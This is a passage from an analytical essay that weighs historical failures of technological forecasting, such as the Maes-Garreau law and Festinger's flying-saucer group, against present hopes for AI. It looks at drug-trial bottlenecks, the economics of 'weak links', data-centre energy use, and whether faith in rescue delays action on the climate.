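AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds a second test on a version of the same data. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20, so the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

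These tests are evidence against the law for human-level AI, but they don't rule out wishful thinking. A 40-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years would have a long time to enjoy it, yet under Armstrong and Sotala's test, that forecast would be evidence against the law. The law may also hold for technologies that could save the forecaster's own life, such as the mind copying that Maes studied.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. About a third of the forecasts placed AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast, regardless of when it was made. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed without AI showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each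 person reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, therefore appeared in both groups.

Armstrong sorted the forecasts again, this time by the forecaster's occupation. AGI in the table stands for artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
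|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the most optimistic forecasters were people trying to build such a machine. Working on it may have made them optimistic, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed. Self-selection also affects surveys. Nick Bostrom relied on expert surveys in *Superintelligence*, and Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the people running the surveys had organised.

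A predicted date that stays twenty years away can result from honest ignorance, though it looks suspicious. Suppose that human-level AI needs an idea nobody has had yet, and that the chance of someone finding it is 3.4% in any given year. The chance of success within twenty years is then about half, so a careful forecaster would say "twenty years" in 1960 and again in 1980. By 2020, however, three twenty-year periods would have passed, and the chance of failure in all three is only one in eight. The forecaster should by then suspect that the yearly chance was lower than 3.4%, unless there had been other signs of progress.

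Armstrong and Sotala note that experts predict best when they get quick feedback on their guesses. Weather forecasters get it the next day, but few people who predict the singularity twenty years ahead learn this way, because most will have changed jobs or retired before anyone can check.

### After the saucers failed to come

The most famous account of how believers react to a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

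Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Martin then announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the disaster because the group had spread so much light. According to the three psychologists, followers who had avoided publicity now eagerly tried to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that contradict each other or the facts. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by persuading others that the prophecy was true.

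Festinger's papers opened to researchers in early 2025, according to Bunk. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used them to argue that the book's main claims are false. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Martin said that aliens had told her to spread the news, and she had clashed with the police over her approaches to high school students. One of her followers had got the prediction into a magazine. The group fell apart soon after the flood failed to come. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

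Riecken had also helped cause what he was supposed to observe. The group treated him as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry". On the crucial night he dismissed Martin's first attempt to explain, walked out, then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials. The researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

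Later research mostly supports Kelly. A 1962 study of Pentecostals found no surge in recruiting after a predicted apocalypse did not happen, and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group found that a failed prophecy left the group smaller and less enthusiastic. Kelly adds that groups that survive are easier to study, which makes survival look more common than it is.

In The Debrief, the historian Aaron Gulyas reasonably objected that Martin and her two closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly counts only belief in that prophecy and in the explanation for its failure, and that belief faded quickly. Many laboratory experiments also support cognitive dissonance, so the theory doesn't depend on this one group.

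The corrected story is a better comparison for technology than the famous version. Martin dropped her flood prediction, took the name Sister Thedra, and taught other messages from space to new students, some of whom seem never to have heard of the failed prediction of 1954. Japan's ministry likewise gave up its logic machines but not the goal of building intelligent ones. If this pattern is typical, expectations return more because disappointed people attach the same hope to something new, or because newcomers never knew about the failure, than because people refuse to admit they were wrong.

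### The one that nobody foresees

Some people who still expect technology to save the world acknowledge every past failure but don't count these failures as evidence against their hope. They argue that the technology that finally transforms the world will be one nobody could have predicted. This argument draws on two respectable ideas.

The first is Taleb's black swan. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he counts the computer, the internet and the laser among inventions whose importance almost nobody saw at first. Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Being slaughtered before Thanksgiving is unexpected for a turkey that has been fed regularly for a thousand days, but not for the butcher.

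An AI that rescues humanity wouldn't be a black swan, because a black swan has to be unforeseen and people have been predicting such a machine since 1959. Particular developments in AI could still qualify. In 2010, hardly anyone expected that training a program to predict the next word would produce a system that could write software.

The other idea comes from Karl Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and scientific methods can't predict what we will learn in the future. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To say what a wheel is, he has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so he invents it.

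Popper aimed his argument at people who claimed to have found the laws of history. According to Fisher and Severini, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has criticised Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns for this same mistake. Popper's argument works well against that law, and equally well against a sceptic who is certain that no great discovery is coming.

But Popper's argument doesn't rule out every forecast. The Stone Age forecaster couldn't have described the wheel in advance, but he could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move logs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs mainly work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but almost nobody can do this for insight. Their example of insight in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis. They guessed from its age that it probably wouldn't be resolved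 soon, and it was resolved 14 years later.

Saying "the next one will be unforeseeable" without giving a date or probability protects the expectation from being disproved. A belief that each decade has a certain chance of producing a technology that saves the world can be checked against the roughly 19 decades since Etzler promised his paradise in 1833.

| Chance per decade | Chance of 19 decades without success |
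|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 524,288 |
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 83% |

The record of failure nearly refutes the first belief, is moderate evidence against the second, and is barely evidence against the third. If a believer won't give a probability, no such record could count against the belief.

The argument that great inventions can't be foreseen also can't defend hope in a particular technology. Someone who says that the great invention will be unforeseeable, and also that it will be AI, is contradicting themselves. Popper and Taleb give a reason to expect surprises, but a surprise could as easily come from a neglected area of biology as from the field that everyone is watching.

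Their ideas do justify keeping many small bets open. Suppose a government has $100 million for research, and each project has a 1% chance of returning 200 times its cost. If the government puts everything into one project, it has a 99% chance of losing it all. If it gives $1 million each to 100 unrelated projects, the average return is the same, but the chance of at least one success rises to 63%. Taleb similarly recommends keeping most of your personal savings somewhere very safe and spreading the rest over many long shots.

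AI itself benefited from a small bet in 2004, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to support a group under Hinton that worked on neural networks, which were still out of fashion. Today's language models descend from that research, while few people now use anything from the far more expensive Fifth Generation project. Such examples are easy to find in hindsight, though, and most of the long shots that funders supported in 2004 are forgotten.

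Some projects don't work on a small scale. A hundredth of the money for a fusion reactor doesn't buy a hundredth of the electricity. And a cheap experiment isn't a small bet if it is dangerous. Still, even for people who think AI is the best long shot available, the principle supports O'Sullivan's objection to putting so much public money and attention into "a single speculative trajectory".

### What sceptics forget

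People remember failed technological promises as hype but take the fulfilled ones for granted. Translation and conversation, two of the Fifth Generation's main goals, now work on an ordinary phone. They arrived about thirty years late and by a different method, but few people think of them as kept promises. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more.

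Sceptics also make predictions that fail. Theodore Modis, a forecaster and long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that most growth follows an S-curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini report that in the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had said that his figure was only notional, but sceptics would probably not accept that excuse from Kurzweil.

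A complete list of forecasts made in advance helps guard against selective memory. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000, including home computers, two-way pocket phones and programmed dreams. Richard Albright asked a panel to score the list in 2002, and it judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. One list can't establish a general rule, but the difference suggests that sceptics should check before judging computing forecasts by the record of flying cars and atomic power.

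## Could artificial intelligence be the exception?

Aeroplanes, laptops and vaccines each do one kind of thing, but people invented all of them by thinking. A machine that thinks better than people might therefore produce remedies of every kind, which is the best reason to expect more from AI than from the telegraph. On this view, AI should be compared with science as a whole. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in 25 do. A long series of discoveries made this possible, along with rising incomes and better public health. Believers in AI expect it to produce a similar series of discoveries much faster.

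The comparison also suggests a limit, because the same two centuries of science made wars deadlier and did not end them.

### A century of biology in a decade

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed version of this hope in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks they could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. That could end most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease, and perhaps extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

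He bases this on how biology has advanced. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. CRISPR also seems to have come late, because biologists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it was a wait for data. Researchers had to sequence many bacteria and show by experiment that the system defends them against viruses.

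Amodei lists five things that would hold back even an AI equivalent to a country of geniuses. Cells and people respond at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits restrict what people can do, and physics sets absolute limits. He is "very skeptical" that biology could advance 100 years in one, and he rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days, because even great intelligence faces these constraints.

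He also promises less for problems outside the laboratory. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less confident about ending poverty, and sees "no strong reason to believe" that AI will favour democracy and peace. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power it is about to receive.

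Other leaders of AI companies make larger claims with fewer details. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* quotes Sam Altman's list of coming triumphs, which begins with "fixing the climate". Altman expected them to come incrementally. He warned that without enough chips and energy, people would fight wars over AI and it would be mostly a tool for the rich.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. VentureBeat's *Watch Google DeepMind CEO and AI Nobel winner Demis Hassabis on CBS* quotes him saying, more cautiously, that "one day maybe we can cure all disease". In February, he told Fortune (2026) to expect "a kind of new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. His main condition is that companies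 and countries coordinate on safety limits.

Hassabis also told CBS News that designing a drug takes ten years on average, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. But the usual figure of about ten years includes testing the drug on people, which better design doesn't necessarily shorten.

### Fifteen days of discovery, six years of trials

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test and approve. If AI makes discovery a hundred times faster, the four years become about fifteen days, but the whole process still takes just over six years. The table shows how much more time could be saved by shortening the tests as well.

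| Discovery | Testing and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 15 days | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7 |
| 15 days | 3 years | 3 years | 3.3 |
| 15 days | 9 months | 9.5 months | 12.7 |

The nine months in the last row is Amodei's figure for approval of the COVID-19 vaccines. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and statistics partly support this. A trial needs about 3,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation, but only about 200 if the improvement is four times as large. But a smaller trial isn't necessarily shorter, since researchers who want to know how patients are doing after a year still have to wait a year. Small trials also miss rare side effects. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that harms one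 patient in a thousand.

AI could increase the number of new drugs without making any single trial faster. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists rough success rates from the FDA, the American drug regulator. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33% the second, and 25% to 30% the third, so only six or seven in every hundred pass all three. If AI chose targets well enough to double the success rate in the second phase, twice as many drugs would succeed. Testing many more candidates at once would also help, but someone would have to pay for the trials and find the patients.

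Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned this reasoning into a general model of research, partly in answer to Amodei. Suppose a project's steps happen one after another, machines account for a third of both its cost and its time, and spending more on a step speeds it up in proportion. Infinitely good machines would cut the cost and the time to two thirds. Spending the savings on the remaining steps would make them 1.5 times as fast, so research overall would go 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast.

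Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The table shows the most that infinitely good machines could achieve in this model.

| Share of human research work that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration like Amodei's would therefore require machines to take over slightly more than half of human research work, however intelligent they were. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that microscopes and particle accelerators also become infinitely good. Jones expects enormous gains to be possible in mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modest ones in drug development.

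The results depend on how much a slow step holds back the others. Jones cites his earlier research, which estimated this for hundreds of fields and found strong bottlenecks in the typical field. But the teams in that research differed in their people, not their machines, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation.

### Weak links in the economy

The economist Charles Jones applies the idea to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) and calls the slow steps "weak links". Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and computers didn't permanently change that rate. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

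Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of his illustrations. If mental work made up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaced all of it, output would rise by only 19%, assuming very strong bottlenecks. Under the averaging rule in Benjamin Jones's examples, output would double. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI, and the difference between the two results is larger than most disagreements about what AI will be able to do.

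*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to estimate future growth from the history of automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last tasks that hold back output. These numbers come from a draft and may change. They also rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines took over and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

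In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints.

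The optimists' best reply is that AI could remove a slow step instead of waiting for it. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response to Amodei on the forum LessWrong, asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. AI has already done this once. Working out one protein's shape could take years, but DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of 200 million in one year. Amodei hopes that better cell models, or even simulations, will replace some tests on animals and people. However, AlphaFold learned from decades of protein measurements, and there is no comparable record of how human bodies respond to drugs never given to people.

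The economic models also don't measure everything that would count as saving the world. As Conversable Economist points out, extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any change in growth.

### Results from the clinic

AI's results in medicine fit the bottleneck argument so far. The clearest example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and can kill within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Getting from that protein to a candidate ready for safety studies took about 18 months, according to the company's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026).

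An early trial then followed 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had four groups, so this result compares fewer than twenty people with a group of about the same size. A larger trial, which aims to treat 320 patients for a year, began in September 2026. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator says approval will take three to four years from the start of this trial "under favorable conditions". This last stage alone will therefore take at least twice as long as the search for the candidate did.

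The company also reported that rentosertib made patients look younger on six "ageing clocks", AI models that estimate a person's age from proteins in the blood. Scientists disagree about how much these clocks reveal, and nobody has tested the drug's effect on ageing in healthy people. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the drug encouraging but said "we do not yet have a definitive trial", according to Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*.

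As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA is expected to decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed the first phase of trials succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, where researchers first learn whether a drug seems to work, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. These numbers are small, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules without being clearly better at predicting which ones would work in patients.

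It is also hard to tell how much of a discovery to credit to the AI. In September 2026, the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reported what would be an important result for a general-purpose model. But according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed something useful, but the discovery is poor evidence that AI can replace years of laboratory work.

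None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, because the five to ten years in it begin only when AI reaches the level he describes. On the ten-year timetable above, a drug that researchers began developing with AlphaFold's help in 2021 would not be due until about 2031.

### Electricity now, savings later

AI's costs to the climate are easier to measure than its benefits. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated in *Energy and AI* that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected this to more than double by 2030, with AI as the main reason. (Data centres also handle video, email and much else, so AI accounts for only part of the total.)

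The agency also estimated that widespread adoption of existing uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut emissions from energy by about 5% in 2035. That cut would be several times the emissions it expected from data centres. But it saw no momentum behind such adoption and warned that the effect could be marginal.

Real trials have been much smaller. In 2023 Google and American Airlines used AI to predict where aircraft would leave contrails, the thin clouds that form behind them and trap heat. On 70 test flights, pilots who avoided those areas reduced contrails by 54% and burned about 2% more fuel. The result is promising, but airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has raised or lowered the world's emissions overall.

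### Answers that nobody has, and answers that nobody uses

More intelligence should help most with problems that people don't yet know how to solve. No one knows how to prevent Alzheimer's disease, for example, so a discovery could make an immediate difference. Other problems persist even though people already know a good deal about how to solve them.

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. In trials, bed nets treated with insecticide cut child deaths from all causes by about a sixth. A net costs just a few dollars, yet only around half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa sleep under one. Donors don't buy enough nets, old ones tear, and some families don't use the nets they have. Climate change is similar. Most economists recommend charging polluters for their carbon dioxide, but the World Bank found in 2025 that carbon prices covered only about 28%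 of the world's emissions, often at a low price. Carbon pricing lacks political support, and an AI that recommended it would be repeating what economists already say.

A new invention can still make a known solution easier to carry out. Amodei suggests a malaria vaccine that needs only one dose, which would be simpler to deliver than repeated treatment. He also suggests altering mosquitoes so that they no longer carry disease, or wiping them out. A similar approach has worked against dengue fever in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, where researchers released mosquitoes infected with a bacterium that blocks the virus. Their randomised trial, published in 2021, found 77% fewer cases in the treated areas. For the climate, Amodei hopes cheaper technology will make many objections to cutting emissions "moot", as cheap solar panels have begun to do.

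Such shortcuts still need permission. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ordered the research project Target Malaria to stop its work on genetically modified mosquitoes. Amodei accepts that people may refuse things that would help them, and he doesn't think forcing them would be ethical.

### The price of waiting

In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". How much harm would result from losing such a bet depends on the problem.

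Waiting does great harm with carbon dioxide because the gas accumulates. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. If it cut this steadily to zero over 25 years, it would emit another 500 billion tonnes. If it waited ten years for a rescue and then made the same cuts, the total would be 900 billion. To stay within 500 billion after waiting, it would have to cut emissions to zero in five years. Machines could remove the extra 400 billion tonnes from the air, but even at $100 a tonne, a target the industry is still far from reaching, that would cost $40 trillion.

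A malaria vaccine in 2033 is no substitute for nets now, because it can't help a child who dies this year. But expecting a rescue can sometimes be a good reason to change plans. If a health service thought a cure for kidney failure was likely within ten years, it would be sensible to rent dialysis clinics instead of building ones meant to last forty.

Psychologists have tested whether faith in progress makes people less willing to act, with mixed results. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour*, by Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens (2014), reported four experiments. People who read that science was advancing rapidly were less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways than people who read that its progress was doubtful. Meijers and Rutjens explained that faith in science makes the world seem orderly, so people feel less need to impose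 order themselves.

This explanation comes from a theory that later research has cast doubt on. One of the theory's founding experiments found that people who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018) repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no such effect. Their result weakens the explanation for the environmental experiments, but it doesn't show that those experiments were wrong.

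Studies of particular technologies also disagree.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gardezi and Arbuckle (2020) | Nearly 5,000 farmers in the American Midwest | Those with more faith in technology were more inclined to put off adapting to climate change |
| Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) | 984 American adults | Reading about some ways to remove carbon dioxide made climate change seem less threatening, which slightly weakened support for cutting emissions |
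| Fairbrother (2016) | A representative sample of British adults | Reading about reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth had no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy |
| Merk and colleagues (2016) | More than 650 people in Germany | People who learned about reflecting sunlight spent more on offsetting emissions |

The survey of farmers can't show which belief came first, since a farmer who doesn't want to change anything may find faith in technology convenient. The German study is the most useful of the four because it measured what people did with money. Its participants may have found the idea of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere so alarming that they preferred to cut emissions. AI could have a different effect, since many people use it every day and it may sound less drastic, but none of these studies tested hopes about AI.

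Governments may be more easily tempted than the public. In *The Trouble with Negative Emissions*, Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters (2016) criticised the computer models that governments use to plan climate policy. Many of these models met their targets by assuming that people would remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide later in the century, which made slower emissions cuts today look acceptable. Anderson and Peters called relying on these removals an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". Duncan McLaren (2020) made a preliminary estimate that it could add up to 1.4°C of warming if the removals failed to arrive and governments had cut emissions less because of them.

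But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2022 that the world can't reach net zero emissions without some carbon removal, because farming, aviation and some industries will be hard to clean up completely. Current removal is still far short of what has been promised. People now remove about two billion tonnes a year, almost entirely by planting and restoring forests. Newer methods account for roughly one tonne in a thousand, or less.

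Governments can hope for carbon removal without relying on it by limiting how much it can replace emissions cuts. The European Union's climate law lets removals count for no more than 225 million tonnes towards its 2030 target, so member countries have to achieve the rest by cutting emissions. Hopes for AI are harder to limit this way because governments don't count its future inventions towards their targets. Those hopes would weaken climate policy less visibly, for example when officials approve a new gas power station for a data centre because they expect AI to make up for the damage later.
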